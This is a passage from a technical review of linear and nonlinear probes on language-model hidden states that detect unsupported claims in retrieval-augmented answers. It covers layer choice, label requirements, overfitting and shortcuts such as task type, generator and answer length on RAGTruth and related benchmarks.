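Xiong and colleagues take the maximum of each feature over the answer instead of the average. This suits their features, which are inactive at most tokens. If a feature is active at one token in 500 in ungrounded answers and one in 1,000 in grounded answers, it will appear at least once in 18% of ungrounded 100-token answers and about 10% of grounded ones. They prove that, for features this rare, the information the maximum gives about the label is approximately

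I ≈ [π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2)] · T(Δp)² / p̄,

where π is the share of ungrounded answers, Δp is the difference between the two activation rates and p̄ is their mean. The information grows with the answer's length and with the square of the difference in rates. The proof assumes that activations are independent from token to token and that answers of both kinds have the same length. In real data, a longer answer gives every feature more chances to appear, so the maximum also partly measures length.

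Reading a single token is sometimes enough. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared their four-layer probe, which averages over the answer, with a version of SAPLMA that reads only the last token at one well-chosen layer. On HaluBench, AUROC was 0.915 for the average and 0.911 for the last token. On TruthfulQA, the last token scored 0.751 and the average 0.729, a difference within the margin of error. When an answer makes only one claim, less information can be lost before the final token, which may explain why averaging helped much more on RAGTruth.

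### Before the answer begins

A probe on the last prompt token produces one score before the model writes anything. Every answer to that prompt, and every word in each answer, gets the same score, so the probe can't show which span will be unsupported. In the ultrasound example, the model could have written "good 3D pictures" or "best pictures" after the same prompt. If three of the six RAGTruth answers to a prompt are ungrounded, all six get the same score, and the AUROC among them is exactly 0.5.

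Such a score can rank prompts by risk. The hidden state may show that the passages don't contain the answer, that the question is difficult, or that models often make errors on this kind of task. CH-Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which a probe detected whether a passage could answer a question. Software could use such a warning to search for better passages before the model starts writing.

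The AUROC of 0.52 for the last prompt token on RAGTruth is surprisingly low. This token comes after the instructions and the documents, so its hidden state almost certainly encodes the task. Error rates differ so much between the three tasks that a score based on the task alone would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on the test set. The 5,000 answers in the sweep may have come mostly from one task, which could explain the low result. Separate sweeps for each task would show whether this position contains anything useful, and until then 0.52 is weak evidence that it doesn't.

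Mrykhin and Malykh had much more success probing before the answer begins. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trains them together with a linear probe, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their probe at the position just before the answer beat an ordinary linear probe at the second-to-last answer token in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The comparison favours the earlier position because only that probe had the trainable vectors, but it still shows that a good prediction is possible before the first word of the answer.

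Their setting may also have been easier for a pre-answer probe, because they trained and tested each probe on answers from the model whose hidden states it read. In RAGTruth, six models answered each prompt, and the observer was not one of them. The observer's hidden states before the answer don't indicate which model will respond, so a pre-answer probe can't account for the sixfold difference in error rate between GPT-4 and Mistral 7B.

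### Combining layers

Combining layers in a probe has so far brought only small gains, which suggests that different layers carry much of the same evidence. The 80-probe ensemble by CH-Wang and colleagues, described earlier, barely improved on the best single layer. Ridder and Schilling joined vectors from several places in the model and found no considerable improvement.

Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their method, LayerMix, scores every layer by cross-validation, trains a regularized linear probe on each of the five best layers and averages the probes' probabilities. The five layers are usually consecutive, such as layers 17 to 21 in Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives average AUROC over three models and three datasets.

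| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Average over all layers | 0.944 |
| LayerMix (five best layers) | 0.954 |
| CLAP | 0.928 |

Averaging every layer did worse than using only the best one, because weak layers diluted the strong ones. LayerMix beat the best single layer in all nine combinations, by at most 0.009 AUROC. Its practical benefit is that nobody has to identify the best layer. Using three or seven layers instead of five changed AUROC by at most 0.002.

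CLAP, the last method in the table, learns how to combine the layers. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues treat the activations from all layers at the end of the answer as a sequence. They reduce each vector to 128 numbers and feed the sequence to a small transformer, which can weight the layers differently for each answer. Across five models answering questions without documents, CLAP's average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.025 higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer.

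Those gains may come from access to a better layer rather than from combining layers, since the last layer is often a poor choice. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, CLAP did better than a linear probe on the last layer but worse than one on the middle layer. However, they trained CLAP on somewhat less data than the other probes and used prewritten answers, which Suresh and colleagues had not designed it for.

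Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that a probe combining four layers beat the best of those layers alone by 0.011 on TruthfulQA and 0.017 on HaluBench. The combined probe uses the differences between layers instead of the layers' hidden states, so the gain may not come only from using more layers. The single-layer SAPLMA probe described above did about as well as the combined probe.

The structure of a transformer explains why the gains are small. Each layer adds a vector to the existing hidden state, so neighbouring layers share most of their content and their probes tend to make the same mistakes. If K probes have random errors with variance s² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

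s² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

With five probes and a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the variance by only 8%. With independent errors, it would fall by 80%.

### What a layer profile shows

A high score at some layer means that a probe can read the labels from the hidden states there, at least for similar data, but not that the model uses the information when it chooses its words. Since each layer adds to the existing hidden state, information can remain readable many layers after the one that produced it, even if no later layer uses it. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe whether the answers change, as Xiong and colleagues did with some of their features.

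A linear probe's accuracy may decline towards the last layer even if the model still has the information. The last layers prepare the prediction of the next word, which may leave the information along directions that are harder for the probe to separate from everything else.

In Llama 2 13B, reaching 95% of peak F1 by layer 4 overstates how much of the probes' improvement over random guessing comes that early, because random guessing already scores above zero. If the peak is the best single-layer score, 95% of it corresponds to about 88% of the improvement over random guessing for news summaries, 75% for restaurant descriptions and 67% for dialogue.

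Word-level cues could account for much of the signal in the early layers. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is, so a linear probe there can only give each token in the vocabulary a fixed score. If annotators often marked numbers, superlatives or phrases such as "family-friendly", those scores alone would beat guessing. After a few layers of attention, the hidden state could also encode whether the same word occurred in the passage. Word overlap often correlates with grounding, but a probe that relied on it would miss the goat bought in Iran, since "goat" and "Iran" are both in the source.

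Such cues could also explain the flat profile across layers for data-to-text writing. Many errors there depend on a labeling convention, such as counting a statement as ungrounded when the Yelp field was empty, and a probe may be able to detect them from particular phrases at any layer. The middle-layer peak for summaries and question answering is consistent with the model needing several layers to compare the answer with the passage. However, linear probes may work better on middle layers whatever property they detect.

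Two additions to the usual sweep would help separate these explanations. A probe on the token vectors before the first layer would measure how well word identity alone predicts unsupported spans. A second sweep, with the documents and question removed from the input, would show how well the probe at each layer does when the model has nothing to compare the answer with. If the scores from the two sweeps differed only from the middle layers onwards, the early scores would be due to the answer's wording and the later gain to the supplied text. If the scores were the same at every layer, a peak in the middle would not be evidence about grounding.

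## How much labelled data a probe needs

Comparing layers and token positions takes only computer time, but training any of these probes also requires answers that people have checked against their sources. RAGTruth has 15,090 such answers for training. A company that wants a probe for its own documents will usually have far fewer, so it needs to know how fast accuracy falls as the training set shrinks.

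### Tokens, answers and contexts

A token-level probe appears to have plenty of data. *LettuceDetect* (2025) reports an average of 801 tokens per RAGTruth example. About 120 of these are labelled answer tokens, so the training set holds nearly two million labelled tokens.

However, neighbouring tokens mostly share a label. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, counted the transitions in RAGTruth's training labels. After an ungrounded token, the next one was also ungrounded 90.7% of the time. After a grounded token, the next one was ungrounded only 0.4% of the time. Itkin also found that each label depends almost entirely on the one before it. In such a sequence, the correlation r between neighbouring labels is the difference between the two rates, about 0.90. For estimating the share of ungrounded tokens, n tokens are then worth only

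n · (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones, or about n/20. By this measure, a 120-token answer supplies about six labels instead of 120. The hidden states overlap too, since each one contains information from the tokens before it.

For this reason, *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), which compares hidden states across three types of induced hallucination, bases its conclusions on prompts rather than tokens. That leaves 15 data points per type, and hardly any of the differences are statistically significant at the prompt level.

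Answers are not independent either. RAGTruth's training set has only 2,514 contexts, each with six answers. If answers to the same context have a correlation of ρ, then n answers in groups of m are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With six answers per context and a ρ of 0.3, chosen here only as an illustration, the 15,090 answers are worth about 6,000. The numbers are smaller still for a single task. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses 4,892 training answers from RAGTruth's question-answering part, and these respond to only about 840 questions.

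### Fitting thousands of weights

A linear probe on Qwen2.5 14B has 5,121 parameters, about two for every context in the training set. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier with k parameters can perfectly separate any k examples, whatever their labels, barring special arrangements such as three points on a line. It can also separate 2k examples for half of all their possible labellings. With one answer per context, this probe could therefore fit random labels perfectly.

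Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on the full-width hidden states with the default regularization, and the probes fitted the 15,090 training answers almost perfectly. The 14B model's probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 in training but only 0.801 on the test set. The team then reduced the hidden states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training examples vary most, without using the labels. Keeping the first 512 directions leaves the probe with 513 parameters, or about five contexts per parameter.

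| Test AUROC | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full width, default regularization | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| 1,024 components | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.892 |
| 512 components | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.894 |
| 256 components | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.881 | 0.892 |

With 512 components, the gap between training and test AUROC shrank to about 0.01, from a range of 0.087 to 0.202. The exact number of components hardly mattered. Rathmayr and colleagues chose 512 by looking at test scores, but this could have inflated their results by at most 0.007.

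Stronger regularization works just as well. In its usual form, regularized logistic regression minimizes

C · Σ (loss on each answer) + ½ ‖**w**‖²,

where ‖**w**‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term grows with the number of answers and the second does not, so at the default C of 1 the penalty has little influence on a probe with 15,090 answers. Rathmayr and colleagues tried eleven values of C and chose among them using only the training set. At full width, the tuned probes had test AUROCs of 0.886 to 0.900, which is 0.006 to 0.010 higher than with 512 components. Both remedies have a similar effect. A probe memorizes its training set partly by putting large weights on directions in which the hidden states barely differ. Principal component analysis removes those directions, and a strong penalty makes the large weights expensive. The authors kept the 512 components anyway because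 that version needs no search, and because they had decided beforehand to ignore gains below 0.015.

Poor capacity control can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. At the default setting, the smallest observer in the table looks best and the 14B model looks worse than both smaller Qwen models, but the 14B model comes first when capacity is controlled.

Nonlinear probes can overfit too. Salehmohamed and colleagues scored their five probes on a pool of 10,000 answers that included the training data, and again on 5,000 new answers. The small neural network that reads the average of all layers and tokens had the highest AUROC on the pool, 0.953, and the lowest on the new answers, 0.744. The probe that did best on the new answers fell only from 0.895 to 0.858.

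### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how test accuracy changes with the number of training examples while everything else stays the same. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their final probes on three times as many answers as the probes in their 5,000-answer layer sweep, and the final probes had much higher AUROCs. These results don't form a learning curve because the test data also changed. They tested the sweep probes on other answers from the training set and the final probes on the official test set. The two groups of test answers differ in their share of ungrounded answers and possibly in their mix of tasks, so the increase can't be attributed to the extra labels.

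*Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs* (Belikova, Polev and colleagues, 2025) addresses the cost of labels for detectors that use hidden states. Parchiev and colleagues cite it as evidence that lightweight probes need few annotations, but their own experiments with SIRIN don't vary the size of the training set.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained probes on different numbers of labelled answers. On TruthfulQA, they used 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and all of the roughly 1,300 training answers, and averaged each result over ten random samples. With 250 answers, SAPLMA and their own probe, DRIFT, came close to their best AUROCs, 0.75 and 0.73 respectively. On HaluBench, AUROC stayed at about 0.91 from 20 answers onwards.

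Levelling off this early is a good sign only if the probe has learned to detect missing support. Twenty examples are enough to find a large, simple difference between the classes, but that difference may well be in wording, since a text-only control had an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, the probes levelled off early at a low score, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't have helped them much.

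*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) has a curve for a model that answers questions about images. Its detector measures how far attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, depart from the way they usually behave on faithful tokens, and passes the result to a linear probe. The benchmark, POPE, consists of questions about whether particular objects appear in an image.

| Labelled tokens per class | AUROC |
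|---|---|
| 50 | 0.936 |
| 100 | 0.943 |
| 200 | 0.944 |
| 500 | 0.956 |
| All | About 0.969 |

Each of the first four scores has a standard deviation of about 0.03 across test subsets and random samples, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. POPE is also easier to learn from few examples than retrieval-augmented answering, because its answers are short and every question concerns one kind of error, a wrong claim about whether an object is present. Fifty tokens from fifty POPE answers contain more information than fifty from a single RAGTruth summary.

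One result on supplied documents suggests that several hundred answers can be enough for a narrow task. CH-Wang and colleagues trained an ensemble probe on about 650 dialogue replies, and it did much better than random guessing. They used no penalty on the weights, but they stopped training after ten passes in a row without improvement on validation data, which also limits memorization. All the replies came from one model and one kind of prompt.

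A proper learning curve for RAGTruth would be easy to produce, since the hidden states need computing only once. Researchers should sample whole contexts rather than single answers, retune the regularization at each training-set size and use the same test set throughout. They could also compare a probe trained on 2,400 answers from 400 contexts with one trained on 2,400 answers from 2,400 contexts. If the second probe were much better, companies collecting their own data should label one answer to each of many prompts instead of following RAGTruth's design of six answers per prompt.

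### Probes and fine-tuned models

The usual argument for probes is that they need fewer labels than fine-tuning a whole model. Parchiev and colleagues compared the two on RAGTruth, using probes on hidden states from Qwen3-4B. The fine-tuned models were two encoders (small language models that read text but don't generate it) and Qwen3-4B itself, trained with LoRA to judge answers. Two models also judged the answers without any training on RAGTruth.

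| AUROC for whole answers | Question answering | Summarization | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe for each task | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.796 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3-4B judge, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3-4B judge, untrained | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.4-mini judge, untrained | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |

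The probes scored higher than both encoders on every task, but 0.055 to 0.090 below the fine-tuned judge. With thousands of labels available, fine-tuning the whole model worked better than probing it frozen. The judge doesn't necessarily need much more compute to run, because a probe on an observer also requires a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. A probe saves a lot of compute only when it reads the model that wrote the answer, whose hidden states have already been computed.

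The probes' advantage over encoders depends on how well the encoder was trained. DeBERTa's score of 0.490 on data-to-text writing is no better than chance, which suggests that its training failed there. Rathmayr and colleagues tested the larger LettuceDetect, also an encoder, on the same three tasks. Its AUROCs were 0.855, 0.746 and 0.897, well ahead of the encoders in the table, and it beat the probes on data-to-text writing. Part of the difference may be because LettuceDetect learned from span labels, which contain more information than one label per answer.

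Parchiev and colleagues conclude that probes are attractive when annotations are scarce. This is plausible because freezing the model leaves only a few thousand parameters to fit. But their comparison uses plentiful labels throughout, so it can't show how many labels the fine-tuned judge needs to outperform the probe. Without any labelled answers, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the best probes. A team with no labels could start with such a judge and add a probe later to reduce cost or delay.

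### Why one study found probes at chance

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods with Llama 3.3 70B. On RAGTruth, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46. The two researchers describe the corpus as an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use activations, but several other teams found AUROCs between 0.8 and 0.9 on it.

Their sample was small. It had 500 answers, of which 400 were for training and 100 for testing. For a detector with no real ability, the standard error of the AUROC is

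√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)],

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of ungrounded and grounded test answers. Their sample divides 153 to 347 between the two classes, so a test set of 100 has about 31 and 69, and the standard error is 0.063. Useless detectors would then often score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62, and a weak but real one could easily end up in the same range. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.05, though, and would practically never score 0.47. An unlucky test set therefore can't reconcile this result with the others.

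Too few training answers could lower the true AUROC itself. DRIFT feeds its probe 49,164 numbers per answer, or 123 inputs for every training answer. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu varied the size of the training set on RAGTruth, scores remained unstable even with all 400 answers. But the same probe did well on HaluBench, also with 400 training answers, so a probe with this many inputs can work when the classes are easy to separate. A shortage of labels also can't explain why methods that don't learn from labels failed. Asking Llama whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.55, and checking an answer against ten other samples gave 0.54. In the SIRIN experiments, an untrained model with one-seventeenth as many parameters had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.79.

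The labels may not describe the answers that the probes read. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as a corpus for which the model responds freely and human experts label the response afterwards. But RAGTruth's labels describe answers by six models from 2023, and Llama 3.3 70B isn't one of them. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the original answers through Llama by forced decoding, the labels apply. If they had Llama write new answers to the prompts, the labels describe other texts, and every method should score close to chance, except to the extent that it can recognize risky prompts. Their description of the method doesn't make clear which they did.

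Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The text puts every method on RAGTruth between 0.43 and 0.57, but the main results table has one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The method at 0.78 is a probe that uses the variation in activations across ten sampled answers. Its score is more than four standard errors above chance, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that no method significantly exceeded chance. DRIFT's AUROC on the medical dataset MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

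A mismatch between labels and answers is unproven, but it would explain why both the trained and untrained methods failed. A shortage of labels would explain only the failure of the trained methods. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by running the original RAGTruth answers through Llama and training DRIFT once on 400 of them and once on all 15,090. Until that is done, the result is weak evidence against probes, and it doesn't show how many labels they need.

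### Synthetic errors

Developers can avoid much of the annotation by creating the errors themselves. CH-Wang and colleagues did this differently for each task. For news summaries, they used BUMP, an existing set of human-written summaries into which people had edited mistakes. For dialogue, they kept the reply unchanged and had ChatGPT rewrite the source sentence that supported it so that the two no longer matched, then corrected the many failed attempts by hand. For restaurant descriptions, they used a program to delete or replace some of the restaurant's attributes, then checked the result.

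The table shows the response-level F1 of the ensemble probe for each combination of training and test data. Organic errors are those that Llama 2 13B made by itself.

| Training → test | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic → organic | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic → organic | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Random guessing on organic | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic → synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
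| Organic → synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Probes trained on synthetic errors found other synthetic errors almost perfectly, but were much worse at finding real ones. On restaurant descriptions, they did no better than guessing. On news summaries, they clearly beat guessing, even though their training set was smaller than the one with real errors. For the other two tasks, the two training sets were the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the drop in performance.

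Transfer in the opposite direction worked well for dialogue and restaurant descriptions. One possible reason is that a model's own errors include most of the kinds that editing produces, along with others that it doesn't. People also wrote the grounded examples in the synthetic data, so a probe trained on that data was never trained on a correct answer by Llama.

Part of the loss may come from the threshold. Half the synthetic examples contain an error, compared with 28% of the organic summaries and 70% of the organic dialogue replies, so a threshold that suits one set may flag too many or too few answers in the other. A low F1 can come from a poorly placed threshold or from poor ranking, and CH-Wang and colleagues don't report AUROCs. A developer could check by resetting the threshold on a few dozen organic answers. If that restored most of the accuracy, synthetic training data would be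 more useful than the table suggests.

### Labels for correctness

Question-answering datasets are another cheap source of labels. A program can label a model's answer without documents or annotators, by marking it wrong if it shares too few words with the reference answer. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on 428,619 answers labelled this way (100,000 for Llama) and tested them on RAGTruth. AUROC was between 0.642 and 0.723, or 0.162 to 0.236 lower than for probes trained on RAGTruth's human labels.

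The comparison is confounded because the probes trained on correctness also used full-width hidden states, different layers and a coarser numeric format. They trailed RAGTruth probes that were also at full width by 0.080 to 0.208. Even so, up to 28 times as much data did not make up for labels that measure a different property. The scores are also no higher than the AUROC of about 0.73 achievable on this test set by knowing only each answer's task, so they may not reflect any ability to detect missing support.

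### Automatic labels

A language model can instead label grounding directly. *Lookback Lens* (2024), which introduced a detector based on attention maps, used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported spans in 1,000 summaries and 2,655 answers to questions, all by Llama 2 7B. It also trained hidden-state classifiers on these labels for comparison. Human judgements agreed with GPT-4o's on 97% of 70 summaries. A sample of that size is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 90% to 99%, and it included no question-answering examples.

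Salehmohamed and colleagues used no human labels. They trained and tested their probes on labels that Mistral 7B assigned to the SQuAD answers, so the best probe's AUROC of 0.858 measures how well it predicts Mistral's labels, including the incorrect ones.

Salehmohamed and colleagues also measured how similar each answer was to SQuAD's reference answers, and these scores agreed only weakly with Mistral's labels, which gives some reason for concern. As detectors of the errors Mistral flagged, the similarity scores had AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.42. The scores may simply run in the wrong direction, since high similarity should indicate a grounded answer, but reversing them would still give only about 0.59. Some disagreement is unavoidable because SQuAD has no reference answers for its unanswerable questions. Only a human check could show how much is due to Mistral.

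More labels can make up for random mistakes. Suppose that a share α of the answers labelled ungrounded are really grounded, and a share β of those labelled grounded are really ungrounded. If the mistakes are unrelated to the hidden states within each true class, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) · (true AUROC − 0.5).

With α at 10% and β at 5%, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.84. The difference between the two classes' average hidden states shrinks by the same factor, 0.85, so estimating it with the same relative precision takes about 1.4 times as many answers (1/0.85²). If a judge's mistakes were random, 1,400 automatic labels would be roughly as useful for training as 1,000 perfect ones, and much cheaper. If the judge always misses the same kind of error, adding more of its labels will not correct the probe.

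It makes sense to use scarce human labels for the test set first. With 500 test answers, 35% of them ungrounded, an AUROC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.04 if each answer comes from a different context. That is precise enough to tell whether a probe trained on automatic labels is useful, but not to choose between two designs whose AUROCs differ by 0.01.

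## Whether probes learn task type, length and wording instead

Training a probe on more labeled answers helps it predict the labels, but doesn't determine which features of an answer it uses. If most answers to one kind of task are ungrounded, a probe can score well by recognizing the task, without comparing any answer with its documents. Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut. This probe would be useless to a company that applied it to a single task, because the cue would be the same for every answer.

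### A rule that never looks at the answer

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues tested a shortcut based only on task type, a rule that flags every data-to-text answer in RAGTruth and no others. The rule had an AUROC of 0.712 on the test answers by Llama 2 7B. Published scores on the same benchmark were 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.714 for semantic entropy probes, which learn to predict how much several sampled answers would differ in meaning.

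The rule's AUROC follows from error rates alone. The rule gives every answer a score of 1 or 0, so many pairs of answers tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half. Let t be the share of ungrounded answers that the rule flags (the true-positive rate) and f the share of grounded answers that it flags (the false-positive rate). An ungrounded answer outranks a grounded one with probability t(1 − f) and ties with it with probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f). Therefore

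AUROC = t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = (1 + t − f) / 2.

Dubanowska and colleagues list error rates for Llama 2 7B of 86.0% in data-to-text writing, 51.6% in question answering and 46.0% in summarization. If the tasks are equally large, data-to-text writing makes up a share t of the answers with errors, where t is 0.860 / (0.860 + 0.516 + 0.460), or 0.468. Its share f of the answers without errors is 0.140 / (0.140 + 0.484 + 0.540), or 0.120. A probe that detected nothing except whether the task was data-to-text writing would therefore have an AUROC of (1 + t - f) / 2, or only 0.67.

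The reported 0.712 comes from the test set, where the error rates are different. Some detectors in the same experiments flagged every test answer, so their precision equals the share of ungrounded answers. Those precisions imply that, out of 150 answers for each task, 123 were ungrounded in data-to-text writing, 52 in question answering and 51 in summarization. These counts give t = 123/226, f = 27/224 and an AUROC of 0.712.

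A probe can easily learn this rule. Data-to-text prompts contain business data in JSON, a structured text format. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognize these prompts from Llama 2 7B's last layer, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0.

### What a pooled score compares

AUROC compares every ungrounded answer with every grounded one, even when the two answers come from different tasks. The table breaks down these pairs for Llama 2 7B's test answers.

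| Pair of answers | Share of pairs | Rule's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the same task | 26.6% | 0.5 |
| Ungrounded data-to-text, grounded answer from another task | 47.9% | 1 |
| Grounded data-to-text, ungrounded answer from another task | 5.5% | 0 |
| One from question answering, one from summarization | 20.0% | 0.5 |

The average of the scores, weighted by the shares, is again 0.712. Only about a quarter of the pairs test whether a detector can tell grounded from ungrounded answers to the same task.

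When Dubanowska and colleagues ran SAPLMA themselves, its AUROC was 0.749 pooled across tasks but only 0.548 to 0.596 within individual tasks. This gap could arise if the probe mostly recognized the task. A detector with the same within-task scores would have a pooled AUROC of 0.748 if it ranked every data-to-text answer above all the others and ranked question-answering responses against summaries about as well as it ranked responses within those two tasks.

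Their logistic probe shows the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.795 on the pooled answers but 0.690 for question answering, 0.656 for data-to-text writing and 0.638 for summarization. The same calculation predicts a pooled AUROC of 0.79. Nearly all of this probe's AUROCs match its precision or recall, which suggests that they were computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities. Computing AUROC that way usually gives a lower value, so the probe may be somewhat better within tasks than these numbers indicate.

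The problem also affects detectors that are not trained probes. ReDeEP, which scores answers by the model's attention to the documents and the influence of its feed-forward layers, had a pooled AUROC of 0.732 but only 0.395 on data-to-text answers, so on those it tended to give grounded answers higher hallucination scores than ungrounded ones.

### Tasks and generators together

Later studies report higher AUROCs, but most still mix tasks, generators or both. The table shows which tasks and generators each RAGTruth score covers. For Rathmayr and colleagues, the table gives the results with Qwen2.5 14B as the observer.

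| Result | AUROC | Tasks | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues, logistic probe | 0.795 | Pooled | Llama 2 7B only |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, logistic probe by task | 0.638–0.690 | Separate | Llama 2 7B only |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, all answers | 0.894 | Pooled | Pooled |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, by generator | 0.811–0.916 | Pooled | Separate |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, by task | 0.838–0.880 | Separate | Pooled |
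| Parchiev and colleagues, best probe by task | 0.828–0.880 | Separate | Pooled |

Even when each generator's answers are scored separately, a probe can still benefit from recognizing the task. The rule that flags every data-to-text answer has an average AUROC of 0.757 across the six RAGTruth models that wrote the answers, with a range of 0.712 to 0.809. The observer probe averages 0.857 on the same answers. Its lead is smallest on GPT-4's answers, where it scores 0.811 and the rule scores 0.776.

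A probe can score higher within a task by picking up the generator's style. The rule's AUROC for each generator implies that 35 of GPT-4's 150 data-to-text test answers are ungrounded, compared with 37 of 150 for GPT-3.5 and between 112 and 138 of 150 for each of the other four generators. Scoring each answer only by its generator's error rate would therefore give an AUROC of 0.83 on data-to-text writing. For the other tasks, published precision and recall figures narrow the corresponding AUROC to the ranges shown here.

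| AUROC on RAGTruth | Writer's error rate alone | Best probe, Parchiev and colleagues | Observer probe, Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70–0.75 | 0.880 | 0.858 |
| Summarization | 0.78–0.81 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
| Data-to-text | 0.83 | 0.853 | 0.880 |

The results on question answering are the best evidence that these probes detect more than which model wrote the text. On summaries and business descriptions, a detector that could only identify the model would do nearly as well as the probes.

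A score based on the task and the generator would have an AUROC of about 0.85 on the whole test set, compared with 0.894 for the observer probe. Only 3.4% of the answer pairs used to calculate the probe's AUROC are two answers to the same task by the same generator. The pooled AUROC is therefore a very poor measure of how well the probe works within a single task and generator.

None of this proves that the probes identify the generator. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one generator's answers out of the training data, AUROC on those answers barely changed, which is evidence against the probe memorizing each generator's style. The probe could still have learned a style that several models share, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and associated it with few errors.

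The decisive figure is AUROC within one task and one generator. RAGTruth has 18 such groups. If group c contains n₁ ungrounded and n₀ grounded answers and has an AUROC of A, the groups can be combined as

A_within = Σ_c n₁n₀A / Σ_c n₁n₀.

This average includes only pairs of answers from the same group, so a score that depended only on task and generator would get exactly 0.5. Rathmayr and colleagues have released their probe's score for every test answer, so anyone could compute the average without running a model. Some groups have too few ungrounded answers to interpret separately. For example, only 7 of GPT-4's 300 test answers in question answering and summarization are ungrounded.

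The few existing scores of this kind vary widely. In experiments by Dubanowska and colleagues with Mistral 7B's answers and hidden states, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.891 for question answering, 0.696 for summarization and 0.582 for data-to-text writing. The question-answering score is based on 31 ungrounded answers, but it is still clearly above chance, and neither task nor generator can explain it. The probes were also at a disadvantage because they read only the last token, which worked much worse than averaging over tokens in the observer experiments, and were trained on one generator's answers.

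Other datasets provide better evidence that probes can work without these two shortcuts. CH-Wang and colleagues trained and tested each probe on a single task, using only answers from Llama 2 13B. The probes had much higher F1 scores than random guessing. Parchiev and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0 and probed its hidden states. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.784.

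### Answer length

Longer answers contain more claims, and one unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as ungrounded. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being ungrounded, the chance that the answer is ungrounded is 14% for three sentences and 40% for ten. A response-level probe can use length to estimate this chance without detecting any unsupported claim.

In RAGTruth's test set, answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. Rathmayr and colleagues checked its influence by sorting the answers into ten groups of similar length and comparing answers only within a group. The observer probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance. The groups still mix tasks and generators, so this control doesn't test whether the probe relies on either.

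Length alone has an AUROC of 0.712 for question answering, but is close to chance for summarization (0.515) and data-to-text writing (0.482). Applying the same control within question answering would be a stricter test, especially since the probe's lead over the writer's error rate is largest there.

Lee and colleagues also found little effect of length in their sets of prewritten answers. Length alone had AUROCs of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval-Dialogue and 0.511 on FaithDial. Removing the part of the signal that length could predict changed their probe's AUROC by at most 0.003.

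### Wording

Datasets of synthetic errors often pair a correct answer with a hallucinated one from a different source. The two answers may then differ in style throughout, and a probe can separate them by style rather than factual accuracy.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested how well wording alone identifies hallucinated answers, using a text-similarity baseline that doesn't use a language model's hidden states. It represents each text by its words, giving rare words more weight, and calculates how similar a hallucinated answer is to the reference answer. The baseline's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They conclude that internal-state methods with similar scores on these datasets may be detecting only differences in wording.

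The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it appears because the baseline uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector wouldn't have and which a correct answer naturally resembles. The published formula also produces one number per pair of answers, so it can't rank one answer in the pair above the other, and the actual calculation must have been different. A classifier trained on the words of single answers would be a fairer test of whether errors can be detected from style alone.

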